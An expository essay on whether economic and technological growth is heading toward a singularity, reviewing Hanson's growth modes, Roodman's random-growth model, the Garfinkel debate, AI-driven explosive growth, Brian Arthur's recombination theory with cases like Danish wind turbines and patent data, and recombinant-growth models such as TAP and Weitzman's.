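In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson rejected the single curve and fitted two million years of world output with three periods of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and growth was about a hundred times faster in each than in the one before. If the pattern continued, a new period might begin within a century, and the economy would then double in days.

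This forecast rests on two transitions, the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry, and Hanson said the evidence only "weakly suggests" it. The numbers also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), which announced an early version, he expected the next mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

No finite number of exponential growth modes can reach infinity in a finite time, but an endless sequence of them could. If the economy grows a few hundredfold in each mode, that is about eight doublings, which take 120 years at the industrial rate of one every 15 years. If each later mode were a hundred times faster than the one before, the next would finish its eight doublings in little more than a year, and all the modes after it would fit into the following few days. Roodman makes the same point, but objects that the model, taken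 literally, implies that the industrial economy was already growing two million years ago among our ape-like ancestors and was too small to notice. The model also doesn't explain what would start the next mode.

### Roodman's random-growth model

David Roodman studied the question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought output indicated the capacity for innovation better than population did. His main series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure comes from multiplying a guess of 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400.

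Earlier researchers had fitted a smooth curve and treated the gaps between curve and data as errors. Roodman wanted a model in which a plague or a lucky invention changes everything that follows. He borrowed the mathematics that financial economists use for share prices, where random shocks arrive at every moment and feed into later growth. Loosely, his equation is

growth rate = sX^B + δ + random shock

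where s is a constant and δ covers steady losses or gains from outside the loop. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If we ignore the shocks and δ, each doubling of the world economy then takes about 68% as long as the one before.

He hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but it didn't. Starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite in his model is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is far larger.

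The predicted date depends heavily on how far history has already progressed. When Roodman ran his model forward from 10,000 BCE, growth exploded by 3000 BCE in one simulated world and still hadn't by 5000 CE in others. The median date of explosion was 1527. On this view, acceleration may be almost certain in the long run, but its timing depends on chance events.

Roodman also tested whether the model could have predicted each part of the record from the part before it. The model could not account for the industrial revolution. In 1820, 1870 and 1913, output was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

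On the smooth version of the curve behind the 2047 forecast, the yearly growth rate is about 180% divided by the number of years left. For 2026 that is nearly 9%, while the world economy has been growing at about 3%. Even 2063, the late end of the forecast's range, would require almost 5%. A model with random shocks allows for some slow decades, so this doesn't refute it. But growth is now well below the path, as population growth already was in 1980, when the size of the population still looked on course.

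Standard growth theory avoids infinite growth by assumption. In Robert Solow's model, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects, which keeps overall growth steady. Roodman removed this assumption and let society invest in technology as it invests in machines. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, each input doubles. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, each input then triples, and output rises ninefold to 36.

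This can happen even when new ideas become harder to find, because a richer economy can spend more on looking for them. But in the example, the population also doubles and triples as output grows. In Roodman's full model, technology reduces fertility, but greater output still pushes population up, contrary to the record of the past sixty years.

David Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up to one simulation, the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinity in his forecast as a sign that the system is unstable and might shoot up or crash. That is a sensible reading, but it makes the forecast much less precise.

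Recent research on productivity is evidence against accelerating growth. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the amount an economy gets out of given quantities of labour and capital, grows by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. Those amounts stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If the amounts stay constant, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence for the same pattern and showed that professional forecasts fit it too. The steps are a problem for any extrapolation, since nobody could have predicted the one around 1930 from the record available in 1900.

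### Was early growth hyperbolic at all?

All of these curves depend on figures for periods when few people kept counts. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) writes that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Even estimates made in the 1970s of China's population at that time differed by up to 15%.

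Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but doubts that this continued an older trend. When he fitted the growth equation to population figures up to 1700, the plausible values of B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both 0, which is ordinary exponential growth, and substantial acceleration, so these figures are consistent with either view. He thinks a one-off transition explains the evidence at least as well, partly because the sources of growth changed so much. Farming societies grew by clearing land and spreading better crops, and organised research played almost no part. The economic historian Brad DeLong, whose long series of world output Hanson used, similarly argues in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013) that the great rupture already happened in the long nineteenth century.

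Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under Garfinkel's post. He conceded the point about the data and illustrated its importance with a calculation. Suppose that population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have been slower before the year 1. But if the estimate for the year 1 is badly wrong, population may only have doubled by 1500. At that rate, it would have grown about a hundredfold over the previous 10,000 years, which is quite believable, so the evidence of acceleration disappears.

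Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration. A series of three exponentials needs more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it's wrong, but he thought it fitted the better-documented years after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that those years would look much the same if they were a single drawn-out transition. He seems right, since the only period with good figures is the one both sides agree was unusual.

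Roodman also replied, objecting that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any value above 0 leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, which his own tests had suggested. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to acceleration, and it is hard to claim more from the figures above.

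The two readings differ less in their forecasts than one might expect. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that if growth comes in modes, the present mode may continue slowly for some time and then give way to a much faster one. Garfinkel himself said that after two jumps in history, a simple extrapolation should put the chance of at least one more above 50%. He gave such extrapolations limited weight, and they also lack the date that a forecast of the Singularity needs.

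### Could AI workers close the loop again?

The population forecast failed because it explicitly assumed that success leads to more people, and that stopped being true. A better fit would not have revealed this, since nearly all the data came from before the change. Fits to historical milestones have the same weakness, and they also lack a mechanism that anyone could check. When a forecast does include a mechanism, checking whether each step still holds is more useful than waiting for the total to depart from the curve.

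The failure is also weak evidence against rapid technological progress. Fewer births removed one source of future researchers, but ideas still raise output. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the essayist Scott Alexander argues that humanity had been turning wealth into people and people into discoveries, until slower population growth ended the acceleration. AI could restart it by turning money directly into researchers. A richer economy would build more computers, run more AI workers on them and get more ideas, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up.

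In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) argues that growth accelerated over the past 10,000 years because labour, capital and technology could all build up as output grew. Labour stopped doing so once families no longer grew with income, which he argues is why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. AI that could replace human workers would let investment increase the supply of labour again, so growth could accelerate again. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, enough to double the world economy in under three years, and judged it "plausible but far from certain" by 2100. Roodman also considers AI the most likely route to another economic explosion.

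If Garfinkel is right about early history, the loop may never have worked as Kremer described, and the argument for AI-driven growth would lack a historical precedent. The reasoning would still hold, because investment could multiply AI workers regardless. The harder condition to meet is that AI must do nearly all the work of finding and applying new ideas. If people are still needed for some of that work, their numbers will limit the pace of growth, and population no longer rises with wealth.

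None of the curves can be used to tell when that condition will be met. Von Foerster's formula describes population and Roodman's describes economic output, and both would look the same whether capable AI workers were five years away or impossible. To predict when explosive growth would resume, a forecaster has to estimate when engineers will be able to build a particular technology and what they will build it from.

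## How do existing parts become a new technology?

The economist Brian Arthur worked out the most detailed version of the bricolage account in his book *The Nature of Technology* (2009). In a talk that year, *Does Technology Evolve?*, he said he had spent thirteen years on the project and studied the history of a dozen to twenty technologies. Every new kind of technology he looked at, from jet engines to methods of sorting data, consisted of components that already existed or that engineers could make from existing ones.

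1. People have a need that existing technology meets badly or not at all.
2. An inventor looks for existing devices and methods that might meet it.
3. The inventor joins some of them, and the combination works.
4. Other people treat the result as a single component and use it in further inventions.

One of Arthur's examples is the laser printer. In the early 1970s, computer printers worked like typewriters and couldn't print images or change the size of the letters. Gary Starkweather, an engineer at Xerox, looked for a better method and considered other ideas, such as writing on a cathode-ray screen, before settling on a laser. Computers, lasers and devices for controlling lasers already existed, as did photocopiers, which form an image on an electrically charged drum. Starkweather had a computer control a laser beam so that it drew the page on the drum.

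The history of radio better illustrates step 4. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) describes a chain in which each invention became a component of the next. Each invention also needed other standard parts.

| Technology | What it does | Earlier technology it used |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier (1912) | Strengthens a weak signal | Triode vacuum tube |
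| Oscillator | Generates a steady wave | Amplifier |
| Heterodyne mixer | Shifts a signal to another frequency | Amplifier, oscillator |
| Continuous-wave radio | Sends and receives signals on a steady wave | Oscillator, mixer |
| Broadcasting | Reaches many listeners at once | Radio transmitters and receivers |

Engineers took this route, but another was possible. In 1906, Reginald Fessenden had already transmitted speech by radio using a high-frequency electrical generator instead of vacuum tubes, so radio could have carried speech without the triode.

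Arthur's theory differs from Darwin's because a new technology, unlike a new species of finch, doesn't always develop through small changes to an older one. For example, nobody arrived at the jet engine by making small changes to the piston engine.

### Schumpeter and Ogburn

About a century ago, the economist Joseph Schumpeter attributed economic progress to "new combinations". According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), he meant combinations of capital and people as well as technology, so a new way of organising a business could count. Arthur said that earlier writers, including Schumpeter, had written no more than a paragraph on the subject and had never worked it out.

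The sociologist William Ogburn went further in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). He argued that the size of the existing stock of inventions helps determine how often new ones appear, and compared the growth of culture to compound interest. According to the biographical article *William Fielding Ogburn*, he considered the accumulated stock the most important cause because he assumed that mental ability hardly changes from one period to another and that demand mainly affects which inventions people use. Ogburn therefore accepted both exponential growth and recombination, and used recombination to explain the growth. But he also expected progress to come in jumps with quiet periods between them, and a smooth curve wouldn't show when the next jump was due.

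### A simulation with logic gates

Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak wanted to see whether combining parts could produce complicated technologies from almost nothing. They used logic circuits, which turn one pattern of 1s and 0s into another. A computer can work out exactly what any such circuit does, so nobody has to judge whether a new combination is useful.

Each run started with one component, a NAND gate. A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1. Otherwise, it outputs 1. With enough of these gates, an engineer can build any logic circuit. For example, sending the same signal to both inputs makes a circuit that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The researchers also wrote a list of useful functions as targets for the program, from that reversal to adding two 8-bit numbers (numbers written with eight digits, each 0 or 1). The program then repeated these steps.

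1. Pick between 2 and 12 components at random and wire them together at random.
2. Compare what the new circuit does with the functions on the list.
3. Keep the circuit if it comes closer to a listed function than any earlier circuit, or if it does the same job at lower cost.
4. Make each circuit that it keeps available as a single component.

In 250,000 steps, about 20 hours of computing, the program produced circuits that could add two 4-bit numbers or check whether they were equal, though not necessarily all in one run. The researchers then cut the list to functions useful for addition. The program found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps using this shorter list, whereas some runs with the longer list took more than 675,000 steps to find even a 4-bit adder.

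An 8-bit adder is very hard to find by luck. Its 16 inputs can form 65,536 patterns, and its 9 outputs can form 512. A circuit could respond to each input pattern with any of the output patterns, so there are 512^65,536 possible functions, or about 10^177,554, and only one of them is correct addition.

The program succeeded because it could build on simpler circuits. The most important was the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. A row of full adders can add numbers of any length. When Arthur and Polak took the full adder off the list, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

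These simpler circuits didn't have to be perfect. In one run, the 2-bit adder developed from a circuit that got two of its three output digits right, which the program had kept because nothing better existed. Occasionally the 2-bit adder came before the full adder, because steps toward a full adder also helped produce the harder 2-bit adder.

The experiment's main weakness is that people wrote the list. The complicated functions on it consist largely of simpler ones repeated in a pattern, so each success helped with the next. When the researchers used arbitrary functions of similar size as targets, the program often failed to reach them. The simulation shows that combination can produce complexity if there are useful intermediate stages, but it can't show that any particular real technology has them. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an extract from his book, Arthur suggests that radar might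 not have developed without radio and people's need to communicate by it. Radio was useful in itself, but a technology with no useful intermediate stage could take much longer to appear.

Arthur reports that the simulation had long periods in which almost nothing happened, followed by bursts. For example, a full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, and 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders soon afterwards. Other runs produced the circuits in a different order, and some of the complex functions never appeared. Every run had the same starting component and the same rules, so chance alone could change the date of an invention a great deal, which bears directly on the disagreement about dates. Real inventors don't wire parts together at random, as Arthur and Polak acknowledge, and thousands of them work at once. Both differences should make real progress steadier, but the simulation can't show by how much.

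### A Danish wind turbine, part by part

The small Danish wind turbines of the late 1970s, including the most successful design, are a well-documented case of building from available parts. *An overview of the history of wind turbine development* (Gipe and Möllerström, 2022) traces today's commercial turbines back to these machines.

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Three blades on the upwind side of the tower | Johannes Juul's turbine at Gedser in Denmark, 1950s |
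| Attachment of blades to hub | Ulrich Hütter's German turbine, 1950s and 1960s |
| Blade mould | The Tvind School, where students and teachers were building a turbine |
| Generator, gearbox, bearings, disc brake | Mass-produced industrial parts |
| Blade tips that turn to act as a brake | Juul's turbine again |

In 1977 the experimenters still lacked good turbine blades. Hütter had found a way to attach a long blade securely by wrapping its glass fibres around the bolt holes, and the Tvind School had copied his method. Erik Grove-Nielsen, a young entrepreneur, bought the school's blade mould and began selling blades that anyone could fit. A group in north-west Jutland combined these blades with ordinary industrial parts and had a 22-kilowatt turbine in 1978.

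That autumn, two turbines with Grove-Nielsen's blades spun out of control and destroyed themselves. He stopped production and looked for an automatic brake. Juul had solved the problem in the 1950s with blade tips that could turn sideways to the airflow. Grove-Nielsen and two other builders replaced Juul's hydraulics with a spring. If the rotor turned too fast, centrifugal force overcame the spring, threw the tips outwards and turned them, slowing the rotor. The farm-equipment maker Vestas later bought the rights to a turbine with these blades and sold thousands of a larger version. Over about three years, Danish makers increased the capacity of their turbines from 22 to 30 to 55 kilowatts.

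The brake that the builders were missing had existed at Gedser for about twenty years, but they had overlooked it. So a component can exist and still be unavailable in practice, because the people who need it don't know about it or don't realise they need it. Gipe and Möllerström think that much of what engineers now know about turbine design was already well known by the late 1950s. Wind power revived only after the 1973 oil embargo gave people a reason to want it, so the timing depended on the need as much as on the parts.

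### Why did the Danish turbines succeed?

The United States responded to the same embargo with a far larger programme. NASA and the Department of Energy paid aerospace companies to design very large turbines, hoping to quickly reach a size that would suit electric utilities. General Electric's two-megawatt Mod-1 recorded no operating hours before it was removed. One of Boeing's Mod-2 turbines was available only 37% of the time, while commercial turbines need more than 98% availability.

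*Bricolage versus breakthrough*, by Raghu Garud and Peter Karnøe, contrasts Denmark's gradual approach to wind turbines with the American search for a breakthrough. The American programme spent about $486 million between 1974 and 1992, three-quarters of it on large turbines, but neither its large nor its small designs led to a viable technology. *Creating Technological Momentum* (Sovacool and Sawin, 2010) reports that the American government spent twenty times as much as Denmark on wind research between 1975 and 1988. By 1990 Danish companies had supplied 45% of the world's turbine capacity.

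Several other differences could explain the result.

- **Subsidies.** The Danish government paid 30% of the cost of a turbine in 1979 and gradually reduced its share to nothing by 1989. American support was generous, but it ended suddenly.
- **Testing.** From 1978 a Danish test station published comparisons of different turbines, and owners who wanted financial support had to report how theirs performed.
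- **Owners.** Many Danish turbines belonged to local people and cooperatives, who passed problems back to the makers. The law classed a turbine as a building, so buyers could borrow for 20 years instead of four to six, according to *Path Creation* (2012).
- **Experience.** Danish engineers came from farm machinery and put reliability first. American engineers came from aerospace and aimed for lightness and aerodynamic efficiency.
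- **Californian demand.** Between 1981 and 1985, more than 95% of the world's new turbines went up in California, where federal and state tax credits covered about half the cost.

Californian demand explains how Danish companies grew so quickly, but not why their machines did better than American ones, since American companies could sell to the same buyers. The difference in engineers' experience fits the bricolage account, in which people who start with different components should make different things. Subsidies, testing and local owners are harder to separate from the Danish method, because they gave builders the time and information to improve their designs in small steps.

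Denmark also did research. *Path Creation* cites a 1986 assessment that 12 of the 25 most important research reports on turbine design in the 1980s came from the Danish test centre. This supports the claim in *Changing the view of wind power development* that research and practical experience were competing approaches within Denmark, and that neither conclusively won.

The size of the American machines is another possible explanation, especially since a German three-megawatt turbine ran for only 420 hours. But the Tvind School's turbine was the largest in the world when its builders finished it in 1978. Its main shaft came from a ship, its gearbox from a copper mine and its generator from a paper mill. It was still running in 2021, although its builders had halved its planned output to one megawatt for safety and had professional engineers to advise them. One turbine isn't enough to rule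 out size as an explanation, but it shows that a large turbine made from second-hand parts could work.

Nobody can isolate the effect of the Danish method by comparing two countries that differed in this many ways. The comparison is reasonable evidence for improving wind turbines in small steps. It is much weaker evidence on whether technology in general comes from recombination, because the Americans were recombining too. NASA consulted Hütter, studied Juul's turbine, and based its own on an American design from the 1940s.

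### What two centuries of patents record

Case studies can be chosen to suit a theory, so a count across many inventions is useful. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) examined American patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes that patent examiners assign to each invention as a stand-in for its components. There were about 161,000 codes, such as 505/160, which means the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing.

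To see how distinct sets of codes are counted, suppose that one patent has code A, two have A and B, one has C, D and E, and one has E alone. These five patents contain five codes but only four distinct sets, because two of the patents share a set. In the real records, about 60% of new patents introduced a set that no earlier patent had used, and this share stayed roughly constant for almost two hundred years.

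Of all the patents, 77% had at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% by 2010. New codes became much rarer after about 1870. By the late nineteenth century, the records already contained about 150,000 codes, more than 90% of the eventual total.

Youn and colleagues attribute the early rush of codes partly to inventors patenting technologies that already existed when the patent system was new. After that, inventors had so many parts that they could keep finding new combinations without adding many more parts. With 161,000 codes, there are about 13 billion possible pairs and about 700 trillion possible sets of three. Most of these are presumably useless. Arthur's example of an unpromising pair is papermaking and the Haber process, which makes ammonia. Whether so many possibilities would make invention accelerate depends on how many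 are useful and how long old parts stay in use.

The way examiners assign codes probably exaggerates the slowdown. When they create a code, they add it to every older patent that fits. The code then dates from the earliest of those patents, even if examiners took decades to recognise the technology as distinct. Technologies that are new today may not have their own codes yet. But a measure that doesn't rely on codes gives a similar result. *The Innovation Paradox* (Sarica and Luo, 2023) analysed more than four million technical concepts from the text of patents and found that their number grew linearly rather than exponentially.

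Codes also identify only some of an invention's components, because they describe what is new in it and leave out the other parts. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent for a "flying machine", for example, covers a method of controlling a flying device, not the whole aeroplane. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a similar international system of codes to predict new combinations, acknowledges that codes describe a technology only coarsely. A code for a slightly better fastener also counts as much as a code for a new kind of electronics.

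New combinations are common but not necessarily important. *The geography of novel and atypical research* describes a 2001 study by Lee Fleming, who found that later patents cited unfamiliar combinations less on average, but with more variation. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) collects further evidence against a simple link between recombination and breakthroughs. In one study of 2,384 nanotechnology patents, those that started new topics came more often from searching within a field than from combining distant fields. In another, of 230,000 physics papers, two common measures of unusual combination were not strongly associated with work that won Nobel Prizes.

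### Components from newly discovered phenomena

Some of the most important components didn't come from combining older ones. In 1930 an engineer could not have designed a nuclear reactor by combining known devices and methods, because nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split. The transistor likewise relies on small electrical signals controlling a current inside a crystal, which researchers at Bell Labs first demonstrated in 1947.

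Arthur raised this objection himself. Ten thousand years ago people had flint and obsidian, and no amount of recombining them would produce a magnetic resonance scanner. He therefore added another source of components to his theory. People occasionally use existing technology to turn a newly discovered phenomenon into something they can build with. The scanner depends on the discovery that magnetic fields and radio waves can affect the nuclei of certain atoms. Arthur and Polak add in a note that all technologies ultimately rest on harnessed phenomena, and that people harness new ones with the devices and methods they already have.

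The history of fission supports that answer up to a point. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons at uranium and found barium, a much lighter element, in what was left. They relied on known ways of producing neutrons and separating chemicals, and nobody could have done the experiment before the discovery of the neutron in 1932. But Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had fired neutrons at uranium in 1934 and had almost certainly split some of it without realising. Physicists had the equipment and were producing the effect for four years before they understood it. Existing technology limited how early anyone could discover fission, but it did not determine what there was to discover or when somebody would recognise it.

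The logic-gate simulation can't show what happens when a new technology needs a different kind of component, because every circuit on its list can be built from NAND gates alone.

If any idea or observation can be a component, the claim that inventions are combinations can hardly be false, and it predicts very little. A defender of the bricolage account would face this problem if they replied that a newly discovered phenomenon is just another component. *Scientific Creativity* describes a study of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions, which found that every one could count as a combination of something. The article even treats Einstein's special theory of relativity as a combination of representations.

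Arthur's version is more informative because it treats combining parts and capturing new phenomena as separate processes. It keeps the useful claim that some things have to exist before others can, but drops the idea that recombination alone explains technology. It also implies that listing missing parts is a limited way to forecast. A Danish builder in 1977 could say that the missing part was a reliable blade, but nobody in 1930 could have listed nuclear fission, which had not yet been discovered.

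This limitation sometimes favours the forecaster who extends a trend. A list of the components available for computers in 1945 would not have included the transistor. Someone who assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper would have been right, without knowing what would make it happen.

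## Would recombination alone produce a singularity?

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, a hundred can form 4,950, and a thousand almost half a million. If inventors can join any number of parts at once, N parts allow 2^N combinations, because each part is either in or out. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* calculates that 266 ideas would allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. If a small, fixed share of combinations work, and each one that works becomes a new part, it seems that invention should accelerate without limit.

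Solé and colleagues credit Brian Arthur with the conjecture that combining existing technologies explains the accelerating growth of technology since the industrial revolution. They infer that such growth would be faster than exponential and that the number of inventions would become infinite within a finite time.

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, makes a similar argument but uses "Singularity" more loosely, to mean a period when major breakthroughs happen within extremely short times rather than a literal infinity. He argues that existing innovations recombine into new ones, and that technology helps people produce knowledge, which leads to more technology. He expects a Singularity to follow directly from this loop, but leaves aside whether growth would level off later.

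In a loop like this, earlier inventions help produce later ones, but the loop doesn't determine how much they help. Savings that earn compound interest also add to their own growth, yet they grow only exponentially. Erden's argument also requires more than recombination, because he argues that AI can't drive the process until it can learn new things without erasing what it already knows.

### Three futures from one starting point

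Suppose a society has 100 technologies and is inventing one new one a year. At least three rules fit that pace.

- **Any two technologies can combine.** Growth is dN/dt = 0.0001N², where N is the number of technologies and t is the time in years. The solution is N = 10,000/(100 − t).
- **The stock grows by a constant 1%.** Growth is dN/dt = 0.01N, and the solution is N = 100e^(0.01t).
- **Any two can combine, but only the newest 100 remain usable.** Growth is always 0.0001 × 100², or one a year, so N = 100 + t.

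| Year | Any two can combine | Constant 1% | Only newest 100 usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 111.1 | 110.5 | 110 |
| 50 | 200 | 165 | 150 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 246 | 190 |
| 99 | 10,000 | 269 | 199 |
| 100 | Infinite | 272 | 200 |

After ten years the three totals differ by about one technology in 110. Historians would disagree by more than that about what counts as a technology. The difference is obvious by year 50, but by then the society in the first column is halfway to the date when its total becomes infinite.

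Inventors in both the first and last columns join pairs of existing technologies. One society reaches infinity and the other never speeds up, only because old technologies stay useful for different lengths of time.

### How quickly do old parts go out of use?

Solé and colleagues work out the effect of ageing when each invention combines k earlier ones on average, for any k. In their model, inventors are less likely to use an older invention than a newer one. An invention's age is the number of others that have appeared since, not its age in years.

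In one version, the chance that inventors use an invention of age a is proportional to a^(−γ). Here γ sets how quickly inventions age, and at γ = 0 they don't age. The singularity condition then follows in three steps.

1. Adding up these chances for all N inventions gives a usable stock proportional to N^(1 − γ), as long as γ is below 1.
2. Each new invention draws k parts from that stock, so the rate of invention is proportional to N^(1 − γ) multiplied by itself k times, or N^(k(1 − γ)).
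3. This is Sandberg's general growth equation with φ = k(1 − γ), so the number of inventions becomes infinite at a finite date if k(1 − γ) is greater than 1.

At γ = 0.5, for example, the usable stock only doubles when the total, N, quadruples. If each invention joins two parts, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If each joins three, N grows at a rate proportional to N^1.5 and reaches infinity in finite time. With ten parts per invention, there is a singularity at any γ below 0.9.

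In the model, needing more parts makes a singularity easier to reach. This is odd, because in practice it is harder to find ten parts that work together than two. The model can represent this difficulty only by a smaller constant in front of N^(k(1 − γ)), which delays the singularity but does not prevent it.

In another version, an invention's chance of being used falls exponentially with its age a, as e^(−γa). The usable stock can then never exceed 1/γ, and once it nears that limit, the total number of technologies grows linearly. Solé and colleagues call the growing mass of forgotten inventions a "black hole" because nothing in it can contribute to new inventions.

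They illustrate this with a society that starts with 5,000 inventions and has a ceiling of 500,000 usable ones. Its early growth is nearly hyperbolic and, if extrapolated, would reach infinity in year 250. In year 213 inventors are still almost as likely to use the oldest invention as the newest, so an observer would see little sign of a slowdown. But solving the full equation gives only about 144,000 inventions in year 250. By year 270 there are about 2 million, and the society adds close to 200,000 a year from then on.

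A further model allows some inventions to come from a single earlier one, such as an existing device applied in a new field. These dominate at first, and growth is exponential. After about 50 years there are enough inventions for combinations of two to dominate, and growth becomes faster than exponential. If the inventions being combined age quickly, growth later slows to linear. Because the same rules can produce all three kinds of growth, we can't rule out a later explosion or slowdown from past growth alone.

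The linear result depends on measuring a technology's age by the number of inventions that have followed it. Suppose instead that each of the 100 technologies in the earlier example goes out of use a century after its invention. A society that has invented one technology a year for the past century has 100 usable technologies and continues at one a year. If it had invented 1.1 a year, it would have 110 usable technologies and produce 1.21 a year, and its rate of invention would rise to infinity. At 0.9 a year, it would have 90 and produce 0.81, and invention would die out. A fixed lifetime in years doesn't prevent a singularity, because a society that invents fast enough keeps increasing the number of usable technologies it can combine.

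Measuring a technology's lifetime by the number of new inventions makes sense where new technologies replace old ones. The horse-drawn plough, for example, would have lasted longer if nobody had invented the tractor. Years are a better measure where a technique disappears because the people who know it retire.

Patents provide some evidence on how long parts last. The economist Charles Jones, in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), cites a finding by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas that more than 80% of the technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. This counts against a short memory but doesn't settle the value of γ, because a technology that appears in one new patent counts the same as one that appears in thousands.

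### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that people could make in one step from what already exists. He and his colleagues turned the idea into the TAP equation, named after the theory of the adjacent possible. If M is the number of things that exist now, the number at the next step is

(1 − Σ)M + A₁C(M,1) + A₂C(M,2) + … + A_M·C(M,M)

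where C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, A_i is the share of those choices that lead to something new, and Σ is the share of existing things that disappear at each step. Unlike the model with a fixed k, this equation adds up combinations of every size.

In the simplest case, nothing disappears and the same share A of all combinations succeeds at each step, so a step that starts with M things adds A(2^M − 1) new ones. If there are 10 things at the start and one combination in a thousand succeeds, the totals after the first four steps are roughly 11, 13, 22 and 3,900, and the total after the fifth has more than a thousand digits.

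Larger combinations are usually assumed to succeed less often, for instance with A_i = α^i for some α below 1. Each step then adds (1 + α)^M − 1 things to the existing M. At α = 0.01, a hundred things lead to only 1.7 new ones per step, but a thousand lead to about 21,000, so the explosive growth starts later but is just as extreme.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes how Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman use this pattern to explain the industrial revolution. People tinker at random, almost nothing happens for a very long time, and then growth takes off. On this view, an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere, whatever the local institutions. The essay objects that the equation can explain a take-off but then predicts ever faster growth, whereas growth in income per person has been remarkably steady for the past hundred years.

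As with the historical milestones, Bellina and colleagues point out that the total in this equation stays finite as long as time moves in steps. It becomes infinite only when mathematicians shrink the steps to nothing and treat time as continuous. In the example with 10 things, the continuous version becomes infinite after about 1.4 steps, while the stepwise version has 13 things after two steps.

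The reason is that in the stepwise version, people can't combine a new invention with anything else until the next step. In the continuous version, they can reuse it at once, so infinitely many rounds of invention fit into a finite time. Real inventors need time to hear of a new part, learn how it works and build something with it. Bellina and colleagues therefore argue that singularities in real systems come from the continuous approximation.

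They are right about the mathematics, but that should be little reassurance to anyone worried about runaway growth. A society cannot have infinitely many technologies, but it cannot have a thousand-digit number of them either. Something has to stop the growth in both versions, and neither includes anything that could. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out external limits such as scarce resources, and that the date of a singularity is therefore practically useless for predicting when growth will slow.

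### Weitzman's limit on testing ideas

The growth could stop if finding out which combinations work takes too many resources. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared the production of ideas to an agricultural research station that breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. He concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones.

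*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates his model with 100 ideas. Researchers test every pair once, and 1% of the pairs turn out to be viable. The rest are like "chicken ice cream", a joke that Jones attributes to the economist George Akerlof. The 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas, and researchers then test every pair that includes at least one of them. If each test costs $1 million, the process goes as follows, with the number of new ideas rounded down at each stage.

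| Round | Ideas | Untested pairs | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

The American economy produced $21 trillion in 2020. Round 5 would have cost less than a tenth of that, but the full amount would have covered less than a seventh of round 6. Until a round costs more than the economy can pay, the supply of ideas limits growth, and growth accelerates. After that, the research budget limits it. Each successful technology adds to income, and society can spend part of that income on more tests, so the economy grows exponentially, like the savings account.

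The early explosion isn't guaranteed either. If only 0.1% of pairs were viable, the first 4,950 would yield four new ideas. These would create 406 untested pairs, with less than one viable idea among them on average, so the process would probably stop there. Unlike the growth equation in the earlier example, this model lets researchers try each pair only once. A society can therefore run out of promising pairs before it has enough ideas to take off.

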